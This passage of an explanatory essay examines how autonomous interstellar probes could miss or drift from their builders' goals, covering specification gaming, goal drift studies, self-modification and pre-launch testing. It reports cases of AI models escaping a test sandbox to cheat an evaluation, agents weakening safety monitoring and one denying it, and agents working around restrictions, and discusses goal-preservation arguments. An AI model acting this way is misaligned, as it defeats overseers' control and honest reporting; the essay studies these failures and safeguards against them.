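Software that learns from training can miss its builders' intentions in two further ways. The first is specification gaming, in which a system does well on its measure of success without achieving what its designers wanted. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) describes an example from July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code. They did this to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation.

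The probe could game its survey in a less obvious way. If its builders count the survey as complete when every square on the map contains an image, it could fill the last 20 per cent with invented terrain that matches the neighbouring squares and earn all 100 points without making another pass. Requiring raw camera data for each square would prevent this particular trick.

In goal misgeneralisation, the measure is correct, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same score in training. In a 2022 example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained software to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the software still played skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end, because it had learned to go right. Putting the coin elsewhere in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels made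 the mistake much rarer.

If the builders trained the probe in simulations where contamination only followed landings, it might learn to avoid landings rather than contamination and still get a perfect score in every simulation. The builders could fix this by adding simulated crashes, which can also cause contamination, but only if they thought of them. The faulty goal would have been there at launch, so this isn't goal drift.

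### Agents that worked around restrictions

In October 2026, two AI companies described similar behaviour in their own systems. OpenAI reported two recent cases in which agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

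If over-persistence was the cause, these cases may be more recent examples of goal misgeneralisation. Training that rewards finished tasks could teach a system to push past obstacles, including those people put there on purpose. That is a guess, and the published accounts do not settle it.

Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

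Both companies chose which cases to describe, so the reports show that this behaviour happens but not how often. For a probe, the lesson is mainly about how ordinary commands are worded. "Clear the fault and resume the survey" could mean repairing the leak or switching off the monitor that blocks low passes. In the reported cases, people found what the agents had done and could respond, but scientists on Earth would learn of a disabled monitor at Alpha Centauri more than four years later, if the probe reported it at all.

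The builders could put the monitor on a separate computer that the planner cannot change. They could also state that an instruction to do a task never includes permission to alter a safeguard, and that such permission must be explicit.

### When failing a task is the safe choice

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, directly addresses this temptation. THE Journal, a technology magazine, reported that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that models must stay within the bounds their operators set and must not expand their own goals, and that any agents they delegate work to must observe limits at least as strict. The last requirement would matter for a probe that carries smaller probes, because it could otherwise get around an order not to land by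 sending one of them down.

The code is still a proposal. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet using it to train models and planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027.

If an office assistant fails a task, a person can usually finish it another way, but a probe may have no second chance. Suppose its engine must fire for six hours to brake into orbit, and a rule forbids firing it without a working temperature sensor. If the sensor breaks an hour beforehand, a probe that obeys the rule will fly past the star and lose the mission. If a mission includes 20 manoeuvres this important, and each has a 2 per cent chance that a rule blocks a harmless and necessary step, a probe that always obeys has a 33 per cent chance of losing the mission.

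The specification also has to state how the probe should fail, including what state it should end up in, as well as when. The leaking probe could abandon its survey by diving into the planet or by going into safe mode, but safe mode would put the moon at greater risk than finishing the survey would.

These drawbacks are a reason to write better rules before launch. They do not justify letting the probe break rules when it thinks it should, since the builders can't predict what a probe with that freedom would do. The builders can instead write exceptions in advance, as New Horizons' engineers did for its Pluto flyby. For example, the sensor rule could allow the braking burn to go ahead if two other readings suggest that the engine is healthy.

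Such exceptions are easier to defend for rules that protect only the probe, because if the engine explodes, the builders lose their own spacecraft. If the probe breaks a rule that protects a possibly inhabited moon, the harm would fall on something that had no part in the decision, and it might be permanent. For rules of that kind, Microsoft's principle seems right even when following it means losing the whole mission.

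### Meeting another intelligence

Instructions for contact with another civilisation would be even harder to write in advance. Bracewell meant his probe to be an envoy between civilisations that might be 1,000 light-years or more apart. Hein and Baxter describe how the probe might start a conversation by repeating a civilisation's own signals back to it. The probe would then learn to communicate in writing, perhaps by exchanging an animated dictionary over television.

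Bracewell saw that the envoy could stir up rivalries by choosing whom to address. He suggested that it speak through a "competent worldwide entity", and on Earth he had NASA in mind. But NASA is a US agency, and an envoy that chose it during the Cold War would have taken a side. Even a well-informed envoy could make a similar mistake on a planet whose politics it knew only from broadcasts.

Baxter proposed that such a probe should not harm the other civilisation or put humanity at risk, for instance by revealing Earth's existence and location to a civilisation that might be hostile. The probe might disguise the direction it came from.

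To hide its origin by turning 10 degrees, a probe flying at 0.01*c* would have to change its velocity by about 520 kilometres per second, which is 22 times the cruising speed planned for Fermi Explorer. Braking into orbit would also remove the clue in its course, but only if nobody had watched it arrive. Reports home would be another clue, since a narrow radio or laser beam would have to point almost exactly at the Sun. A probe trying to keep its origin secret might therefore have to stop reporting just when it had its most important news to send.

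Harm is also hard to define. In Clarke's novel *The Fountains of Paradise*, a probe called Starglider reaches the solar system after 60,000 years, speaking English and Mandarin learned from broadcasts. It reveals almost no advanced technology, so it would satisfy a rule against passing on dangerous inventions. But it also picks apart Thomas Aquinas's arguments and does lasting damage to religion on Earth. Its makers may have intended that damage, or they may have considered such a discussion harmless.

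Silence is a sensible default because the probe can send a message later but can't take one back. Silence could still do harm if, for example, the probe discovered an asteroid that would hit an inhabited planet in three years and the inhabitants hadn't noticed it. Warning them would reveal the probe and break a strict rule against interference, but staying silent would break a rule against allowing harm. Earth could not answer in time, so the builders would have to decide before launch which rule takes priority.

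Hein and Baxter propose using public debate to decide how to weigh the benefits of contact against the risks of exposure, then giving the probe the result as a protocol. They mention the guidelines for planetary protection and an early protocol for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, as models. The SETI protocol, from 1989, calls for international consultation before anyone replies to a signal. A probe could follow it at first by watching quietly and reporting what it finds, but could not do so if extraterrestrials had already found the probe and were on their way to it.

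### Does a difference in goals make an opponent?

Hein and Baxter treat an encounter as a game in which each side has its own reward function, a formula that scores every outcome. They call a game cooperative if the reward functions are identical and competitive if they differ. Because so many reward functions are possible, a probe and an alien intelligence would almost certainly have different ones, and Hein and Baxter conclude that a one-on-one encounter between them is "necessarily competitive".

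The conclusion follows from their definition, but that definition covers many games in which neither side wants the other to lose. If one side's rewards are double the other's, the reward functions differ even though both sides want the same thing. Game theorists normally reserve "fully competitive" for zero-sum games, where any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Hein and Baxter themselves list general-sum games, which allow shared gains, among the possible types of encounter.

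Suppose the probe and a civilisation each choose one of two radio channels. They can talk only if they choose the same one, and each finds a different channel more convenient:

| | Civilisation chooses A | Civilisation chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe chooses A | probe 3, civilisation 2 | both 0 |
| Probe chooses B | both 0 | probe 2, civilisation 3 |

The two sides have different reward functions, but both do better by agreeing on either channel than by choosing different ones. A probe that assumed it faced an enemy would choose at random, picking A 40 per cent of the time, because this guarantees it an average of 1.2 points whatever the other side does. It would get at least 2 points if both sides agreed on a channel.

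The large number of possible goals also makes perfect opposition unlikely. If each side ranked four outcomes at random, the chance of identical rankings would be 1 in 24, as would the chance of exactly opposite rankings. With ten outcomes, each chance falls to about 1 in 3.6 million, so most encounters would fall somewhere between full agreement and full opposition.

That does not make them safe. If the two sides each ranked four outcomes at random, their first choices would differ three quarters of the time. Real goals would not be random, and two machines that both need metal and energy might fight over the same asteroid. The probe should therefore start without assuming that the other side is a partner or an enemy, and revise its estimate as it watches.

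### Can a weaker machine check a stronger program?

Hein and Baxter also argue that a probe could not prove that a more advanced alien program is safe, even if it had the program's entire code. It might receive such a program in a radio signal. Their argument relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a system can prove about its own proofs. For any statement X, the theorem can be written:

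If a system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true", then it can prove X.

They take X to be "the alien program is safe". By Löb's theorem, if the probe could prove that its proof of safety would be trustworthy, it could also prove that the program is safe. They hold that a machine with weaker powers of deduction could not prove the program safe, so it could not prove that its proof would be trustworthy either.

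The argument assumes what it needs to establish. Löb's theorem links two things the probe might be able to prove, but it does not rule out both. The claim that a weaker machine can never prove a stronger program safe is a separate assumption, and it is false for many programs. (The theorem causes more difficulty for a machine that wants to trust its own rewritten successor, which the next section discusses.)

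Suppose the alien program searches for mathematical proofs by methods the probe cannot follow. The probe runs it inside a simple simulated computer with a fixed block of memory, no connection to other equipment, and a counter that stops it after a billion steps. The program can return only a single digit. The probe can prove that no program running there will fire a thruster or run for ever. This proof requires understanding only the simulated computer, so it holds however sophisticated the program is.

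A stronger machine can also help a weaker one by supplying a proof along with the program. Checking a proof that spells out every step is routine, even if finding it took great ingenuity. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described a practical version, called proof-carrying code, in which the receiving computer checks the proof before it runs the program. The aliens would have to prove the property that the probe requires, using rules of logic that it accepts.

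No computer, however powerful, can decide correctly for every possible program whether that program will ever do some forbidden thing. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to this result. A probe can work within this limit by running only programs it can prove safe, though it will then reject some harmless ones.

A proof also covers only what its assumptions describe, and a real computer may have flaws that its mathematical description leaves out. The OpenAI models that escaped in July were inside an isolated environment too. Even a number from 0 to 9 could do harm if the probe took it as advice about where to fly.

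Hein and Baxter acknowledge that formal proof may not apply to a real encounter. Even without Löb's theorem, their broader conclusion holds that nobody can guarantee an encounter will be safe. The probe would probably never see an alien machine's code and could not write a complete description of the machine's surroundings, so it would have to judge the machine by its behavior. They suggest that empathy might help the two sides understand each other, although they have no evidence that an alien machine would have any. They also imagine the probe withdrawing or, if the other side proves hostile, destroying itself.

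## How learning and self-modification could change a probe's goals

After fifty years at another star, a probe might be almost as hard for its builders to predict as an alien machine. It would have learned things they never knew, and it might have rewritten parts of its own software.

A probe has to learn facts and adjust its methods to be useful. If its goals are mixed in with the rest of its software, learning can change them too, even when the computer makes no errors. Error-correcting codes do not prevent this, as Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines whether institutions run by AI could keep the same values for millions of years.

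### A goal in a file and a goal in a network

The builders could write the probe's goal as a short program in a separate file. This program would score possible outcomes, the rest of the software would predict which outcome each action leads to, and learning would change only the predictions. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes the economist Robin Hanson on similar designs, which keep values in small parts that are stored in several copies and insulated from changes elsewhere. Hanson thinks these values might drift much less than people's do, although competition between systems could still change which values prevail.

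A language model has no such file. Each of its billions or trillions of parameters can affect many kinds of behaviour. As a very simple example, suppose that a rover multiplies its estimate of any hazard by one learned number, *w*, and stops if the result is above 0.5. At first *w* is 1, and the rover keeps stopping unnecessarily on gentle slopes. Training lowers *w* to 0.8, and the rover now crosses them. But it will now stop for any hazard only when its estimate is above 0.625, so the training on slopes has unintentionally made it less careful around everything else, including a dark patch that may be alive.

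Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar side effect in real models. They tested models that had improved themselves by inventing coding problems and learning to solve them. All of them gave safe answers less often after the training. The researchers then ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two models, checking safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually. These were small models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be different in larger ones.

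A separate file still depends on the parts that learn, so it is less safe than it looks. If the file forbids landing within 100 kilometres of anything alive, a learned detector has to identify what is alive. When the detector changes, the rule applies to different things, even though the file is unchanged.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

The probe might guard against such changes itself. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goal-seeking systems would. He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent can predict that its altered self would destroy books, which is a terrible outcome by its current goal, so it will resist the change. Omohundro concluded that "systems will go to great lengths to protect their utility functions" (quoted by Tomasik), meaning the formulas that score outcomes.

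The argument that an agent will protect its goals assumes that it has something like a utility function, can foresee how a change would affect its later behaviour, and judges the result by its present goal. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens when some of these assumptions fail. An agent that scores the future by whatever goal it will have at the time has a reason to adopt a goal that is easy to satisfy. An agent that ignores the possibility of modifying itself may change its goal by accident. Tomasik points out that an advanced AI might be a collection of parts with no overall utility function, as human brains seem to be, in which case it is unclear what it would protect.

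Even an agent that meets all the assumptions will risk losing its goal if the expected result is better. Suppose an upgrade would let the probe achieve 20 per cent more, but has a 10 per cent chance of replacing its goal with one that is worthless by its present standards. The probe would accept the upgrade because the expected result is 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08 times what it could achieve otherwise. If it is offered ten such upgrades, and the gains multiply, it will accept them all. On average it will achieve about 2.2 times as much, but the chance that its original goal survives is only 35 per cent. Builders who had paid for one probe would probably prefer it to achieve less but keep its goal reliably, so they would need to cap the total risk from all its upgrades.

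Much smaller risks also add up. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argued that an AI that makes a billion successive modifications without proving them correct is certain to go wrong, because each one carries a separate chance of failure. If a probe modified itself once a day, with a one-in-a-million chance each time of damaging its goal, the total chance of damage would be 14 per cent over the 424-year flight to Proxima at 0.01*c*, and 97 per cent over 10,000 years.

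This reasoning holds if the failures are independent and nothing repairs them. A probe that regularly returned to a trusted version would not accumulate risk in the same way. Proof is also fallible, because one false assumption can undermine every proof that relies on it. Tomasik also suspects that the more freely a system can learn, the harder it is to prove anything about it.

### When concepts stop fitting the world

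Even if a probe protected its goal from any change, learning a new model of the world could leave it unable to tell what the goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer mean anything in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as real.

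His proposed solution is to translate the goal. The agent looks for a table that matches each state in its new model with one or more states in the old one, and for a second table that goes the other way. It adjusts both until each model can predict the other's results as closely as possible. The value of a new state *s* is then the average value of the old states *s*′ that it corresponds to, weighted by the probability φ that the table gives to each match:

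*U*(new state *s*) = Σ φ(*s*′ | *s*) × *U*(old state *s*′)

de Blanc tried this on a simple case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. His program found the translation in the second column below. The last column shows what the same translation would do to a different goal, standing in the third of the four old positions.

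| New position | Matching old position | Value if the goal is the right-hand end | Value if the goal is old position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right-hand end carries over intact because the agent can see it. Old position 3 carries over only partly, because the agent's sensors cannot tell the middle positions apart, so the agent treats the new middle of the corridor as half right. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computing for large models.

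Suppose a probe's mission specification forbids wiping out any species, and at another star it finds microbes that exchange genes so freely that the concept of a species hardly applies. One reasonable interpretation counts them all as a single species, so destroying one patch of microbes does no serious harm. Another counts 40,000 species, and any patch might contain the last of one. More measurements would not settle which interpretation is right, because that depends on what the builders cared about. A record of their reasons would help more than a better definition of species.

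A goal defined by the probe's sensor readings would keep its meaning when the probe's theories change. But as de Blanc points out, builders care about what happens in the world, and a reading is only a stand-in for that. A probe whose goal was a high reading from its oxygen sensor could achieve it by opening an oxygen tank next to the sensor.

### Could a Gödel machine choose its own goals?

Hein and Baxter suggest the Gödel machine as a design for a Philosopher, the type of probe that plans its own research. They write that such a probe could modify its software and hardware to suit its surroundings and "even set its goals". Whether that is true depends on how the machine decides to change itself.

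Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes these steps:

1. The builders load a program with two parts. One runs the probe, and the other searches for proofs.
2. They add axioms, which are statements the machine takes as true. These describe its hardware, its starting software, what people know about its environment, and its utility function.
3. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, giving more time to the ones it considers likelier to succeed. These programs can add only axioms, recorded observations and conclusions that follow from earlier lines.
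4. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would give a higher expected utility than keeping the present one and continuing to search.
5. If it finds one in time, it hands control to the new program, which may rewrite anything, including the searcher and the utility function.

The fourth step compares a rewrite with continuing to search, so the machine will not accept a mediocre improvement if further searching is likely to find a much better one soon. Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, each change is the best available in this sense.

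The machine can therefore change its utility function, but Schmidhuber adds that it can do so only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Suppose a probe earns points for mapping minerals. It would not start collecting metal for its own sake, because that would earn fewer points under the present rule. It might, however, adopt a simpler scoring rule that takes less computing. If the simpler rule leads to choices that earn 98 per cent as many of the original points, and the computing it saves lets the probe map 10 per cent more ground, the probe earns 1.078 times as many of those points overall. Hein and Baxter's remark is right about goals like this one, which serve the purpose the builders chose, but wrong if they meant that the probe could choose a new purpose.

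After the switch, the machine would use the simpler rule to judge the next change. If each new rule agreed with the one before it in 98 per cent of cases, and the disagreements accumulated, the thirty-fifth rule would agree with the original only about half the time. Schmidhuber's solution is to require the first proof to cover every later change that it makes possible, judged by the present utility function. A machine that could find such proofs would not drift from its original goals, but it would have to ignore any useful change for which it could not find a proof, and there may be many.

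Even with true axioms, a Gödel machine can go wrong if its builders choose the wrong utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the sum of the rewards the machine expects to receive. If a probe were rewarded whenever its camera detected minerals, and its axioms allowed the proof, it could prove that it should hold pictures of minerals in front of the lens, while still pursuing exactly the goal its builders wrote.

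### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, which makes it difficult to construct a proof that covers all later changes. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why this limit is a problem for a machine that redesigns itself, and called the problem the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose a probe acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it designs a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It cannot check every action the successor will take, so it needs a general argument that all of them will be safe. It could argue that the successor will act only on proofs of safety and that anything these axioms prove is true. But then it would have to prove that its own axioms never prove anything false. By Löb's theorem, it could prove this about every statement only if it could prove every statement, including false ones.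 If its axioms are consistent, it therefore cannot approve a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule.

A probe could approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Axiom systems can be arranged in levels, each adding the assumption that the system below it is reliable. A probe that starts at level 100 can approve a successor at level 99, which can approve one at level 98. With one redesign every ten years, the probe would run out of levels after 1,000 years. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid running out, but described them as only a partial solution.

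A probe that trusts its successors too easily could put off an important task forever. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that a badly designed agent can do this. Suppose a probe has to send its results home once, at any time, and redesigns itself every night. Each version proves that the next one will send the results, so it does other work instead, and no version ever sends them.

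In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a partial answer called logical induction. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually comes to rely on its own future probabilities without proof that they will be right. It needs an impractical amount of computing, and it deals with a successor's beliefs rather than its goals.

The obstacle is a reason to design a real probe so that it does not need such a general proof. The old software could stay in charge and let the new software only propose actions, each with its own proof. The old software would check each proof before the probe acted, so it would not have to assume the new software was reliable. This would be slow, and the proofs would cover only properties that the builders had managed to define, such as a limit on engine firings near a moon.

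### Goal drift in language-model agents

The first probes with advanced AI would probably use learned models rather than proof searchers, and researchers have begun to measure how well such models keep to a goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the models to pursue one goal, such as keeping carbon emissions low, and used simulated e-mails and news articles to push them towards another, such as higher profits. Each goal was served by different shares, so the researchers could tell from a model's purchases which goal it was pursuing. A model that normally spent 80 per cent of its budget on shares that served its assigned goal, but only 60 per cent under pressure, had a drift score of 0.2.

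The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how much the models drifted. When the instructions simply told the models to maximise profits, their scores over 30 rounds of trading ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models did worst. When the instructions added that profit was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions, the models drifted little. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from incomplete instructions, since a fund manager might reasonably pay attention to what investors say they want.

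The models did worse when they had to return to a goal. Arike and colleagues told them to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch to cutting emissions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 rounds, with more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of history. Models were more likely to keep old shares they should have sold than to buy new ones they should have avoided. An interstellar probe would face a similar switch when, after centuries spent on its own survival, it had to start taking risks for science.

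To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated one token. The models mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main problem. When the researchers replaced the models' past replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the models were copying patterns in their own history, though most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

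Newer models drift less under the same pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Several continued its behaviour, even though the original goal was still in their instructions. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal within the test's ten rounds. In a harder version, most models named the correct goal but kept the wrong shares. A fresh copy of a probe's software could similarly pick up a predecessor's drift by reading its logs.

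An agent's goals can also drift more easily in one direction than another. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave programming agents 12 tasks in a row, with an instruction that favoured one value over another. In one case, the instruction was to save time by skipping a security check, while the code contained comments in favour of keeping it. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. It broke the reverse instruction, to keep the check despite pressure to save time, far less often. This is probably because its training had given it a strong preference for security. A probe whose training had rewarded curiosity might likewise start to disobey an order to stay away from an interesting moon.

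None of these tests let the models learn permanently. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote notes on useful strategies during three rounds of programming problems. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them, although its parameters had not changed. The researchers also describe a customer-service agent that learned from its records that refunds led to good ratings and began offering refunds nobody had asked for. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) presents this as a general risk for agents that keep adapting after release, because immediate feedback can come to outweigh what they learned in training.

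The most encouraging results come from long tasks in which nobody is trying to divert the agent. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built video games from written descriptions, typically over several hours and roughly 1,000 calls to the model. An AI reviewer examined samples of three systems' work and judged that between 96 and 100 per cent of the actions served the task. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that fitted its original plan fell from 100 to 91.4 per cent towards the end. But all the sampled actions still served the goal, and most of the unplanned work was for additions approved after the plan was written.

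A probe would also have to change its plans, so a test for goal changes must distinguish them from changes of plan. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that no accepted test yet does so. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) suggests separating two kinds of failure. In commitment drift, the goal disappears from the information the agent is working with, so a probe might forget that it should protect a moon. In binding drift, the agent keeps the goal but loses track of which object it refers to, so the probe might protect the wrong moon. Repeating the instruction could fix commitment drift but not binding drift.

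### What hours can show about centuries

Suppose 1,000 agents each work for eight hours, 8,000 hours in total, and none drifts. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one drift in about 2,700 hours, or some 3,300 drifts in 1,000 years of continuous work. The real risk might be far lower, but the test could not show that.

However, a probe would do much less than the length of its mission suggests. The 100-watt probe considered earlier could run its main computer for about 14 minutes a day, so in 50 years at Proxima it would accumulate only about 4,300 hours of thinking, or six months. It would have learned nothing during the flight, because its main computer would have been off. The builders could therefore reproduce the same amount of experience on Earth. If they ran 300 full-length rehearsals and saw no drift, they could be 95 per cent confident that the risk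 of drift on a mission was below 1 per cent, in conditions like those of the rehearsals.

Short runs cannot replace those rehearsals, however many there are, because drift from accumulated notes or repeated training might appear only after months. Running a thousand agents for eight hours each would not test for that. *Agents in the Large* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks do not cover agents that serve for long periods while their knowledge and tasks change. Even a six-month rehearsal would use an invented planet, so it might leave out the discovery that would disrupt the probe's concepts.

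### Resets, fresh judges and votes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that individual AI systems might drift, but that an institution could probably keep its goals anyway. It could reset its systems to a trusted state, consult unchanged copies, have less experienced copies supervise the others, and take votes. These remedies would work differently on a lone probe, because the institution they describe has as many AI systems as it needs.

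A reset is the simplest. Suppose a probe has a 1 per cent chance each year of drifting, and stays that way until its next reset. Suppose too that it learns as in the earlier example, scoring 0.05 for its first five years in an unfamiliar place and 0.6 after that. These are the results over 50 years:

| Policy | Average score before allowing for drift | Share of time with drifted goals |
|---|---|---|
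| Never reset | 0.545 | 21% |
| Reset every 10 years, keep nothing | 0.325 | 5% |
| Reset every 10 years, keep notes that cut relearning to six months | 0.523 | 5% |
| Reset every 5 years, keep nothing | 0.05 | 2.5% |

Keeping notes gives up little of the probe's knowledge, but it avoids most of the drift only if the notes do not carry the drift with them. The 5 per cent in the third row assumes that they do not, although experiments by Menon and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues show that both logs and notes can. It would be safer to keep measurements, maps and records of faults, and discard advice about what to do. The new copy would then take longer to relearn its work, so the score would fall between the second and third rows. A reset also does not help if the planet itself causes the drift, since each new copy would have the same experiences and might change in the same way.

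Formation Research, which looks for ways to stop bad values from becoming permanent, proposes regularly restarting AI systems. A restarted system would return to earlier goals that no longer fitted the world, and so might lose its hold on power. A probe that returned to its launch state after 300 years would have the same weakness. It might try to use an instrument that had broken two centuries earlier, or act on wishes its builders had since changed.

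Another option is to leave the experienced system running and ask a fresh copy about important decisions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs that learning has changed a goal: the experienced system's aims plainly contradict the stored goal, a fresh copy rejects the experienced system's reasoning after receiving an accurate summary of it, or several fresh copies reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they receive the arguments. For example, if a probe decided after 30 years that it was acceptable to land beside the dark patch, it could start up its launch version and present its argument for landing.

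On a lone probe, the system under suspicion would have to write the summary. It could unintentionally mislead the fresh copy by leaving out what it no longer considered important. Access to the raw measurements would help, but the copy might need years to understand them. Finnveden and his co-authors propose giving different summaries to different copies and letting the copies discuss what the others should hear. This would reveal some omissions, but not facts missing from every summary.

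A supervisor can check a system's actions during ordinary work. It has less chance to drift because it spends less time on the material than the system it watches, and it only has to recognise disastrous actions. Goal drift is hard to supervise because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, it builds up from actions that each look plausible. The paper also describes a supervising agent trained to detect and correct drift during a task. On a probe, a supervisor would be most useful for irreversible actions such as landing, using the last of the fuel or deleting data, because it could judge these without understanding all the science behind them.

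A vote protects against random mistakes. Suppose that five fresh copies judge a proposed landing, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

That is about one wrong decision in 100,000. But the copies have the same training and may have read the same misleading measurement. If a shared cause has a 0.1 per cent chance of making them all wrong, the overall risk rises to about one in 1,000. With nine copies, the risk from independent mistakes would fall to about one in 80 million, but the overall risk would still be about one in 1,000. A probe that took one such vote a month for 50 years would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one wrong result, compared with 0.6 per cent if mistakes were independent. Models with different designs and training would be less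 likely to share a mistake, but the builders would have to provide them before launch.

A probe could make all five judgements on one computer by storing one protected launch version and running it five times with different summaries. If each judgement took 20 minutes and the probe could compute for 14 minutes a day, all five would take about a week. That is acceptable for a decision about landing on a planet, but far too slow during a braking burn, when the probe would have to rely on fixed rules. A gram-scale craft on a fast flyby could avoid the problem by not learning at all, since it would have only a few days to use what it learned.

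For a larger probe that stays at its target, the best approach is probably to keep the main model's parameters fixed, record new knowledge in notes, periodically delete any advice from those notes, and have fresh copies of the model vote on every irreversible action. The probe could still learn what lives on the planet, but it would be worse at developing new skills than one that could retrain itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also mention a more extreme precaution, avoiding any information or line of thought that might unsettle the original values. This could suit an institution that only wanted to preserve itself, but it would defeat the purpose of a Philosopher, whose builders would have sent it to find things that did not fit their ideas.

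## What can be tested or proved before launch

A probe that votes on irreversible actions and never retrains its main model should be safer than one that takes neither precaution, but its builders would want evidence of that before launch. Universe Today's article on Ellery's review says there is no way to test how an onboard AI would respond during so long a trip. That is true of the complete machine, since nobody can run one for a thousand years first, but builders can run shorter tests and prove some properties of the software.

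### Why testing needs 300,000 years

Suppose that a probe has the same small chance of failing in every year, λ. The chance that it runs for *T* years without a failure is then e^(−λ*T*). Many probes can share the work, so 100 probes running for ten years count as 1,000 probe-years. If a test of *T* probe-years ends without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the rate at which so good a result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

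e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/*T*, or about 3/*T*

The two Voyagers have each flown for 49 years without being lost, a total of 98 probe-years, which puts the upper bound on their loss rate at about 3 per cent a year. A probe with that loss rate would have a 47 per cent chance of being lost during a 21-year flight. The Voyagers' true rate may be far lower, but two spacecraft are too few to establish that, and engineers on Earth kept repairing both.

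To show that the risk of failure over 1,000 years is below 1 per cent, builders must show a rate below one failure in 100,000 years, which takes about 300,000 probe-years of testing without a failure. For the same level of risk, any mission needs about 300 times its length in failure-free testing: 6,300 probe-years for the 21-year flight, 127,000 for the 424-year flight and 3 million for a voyage of 10,000 years. A single failure in the test for the 1,000-year mission would raise the requirement from 300,000 to about 470,000 probe-years. Correcting the fault would create a new design, and strictly the builders should then start counting again. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that even a repaired program may need a new certificate for its remaining failure rate.

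The test also has to resemble the mission. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each case to be as likely to come up in testing as in real operation. Builders could come close to this for the cruise, when little changes, but they do not know which cases will come up at a planet nobody has visited, let alone how often.

Forethought suggests testing AI systems in simulated high-stakes situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Such tests are good for finding faults, but they don't measure how often a probe would fail overall, because the testers chose hard cases. Even randomly sampled tests give an uncertain estimate. Three failures in 1,000 random runs suggest a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, but a program with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would fail at least three times in about 8 per cent of such sets of 1,000 runs.

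### Parallel copies and accelerated ageing

Running 30,000 copies for ten years would supply the 300,000 probe-years. Builders could run that many simulated copies of the software, or test that many chips, though nobody could afford that many starships.

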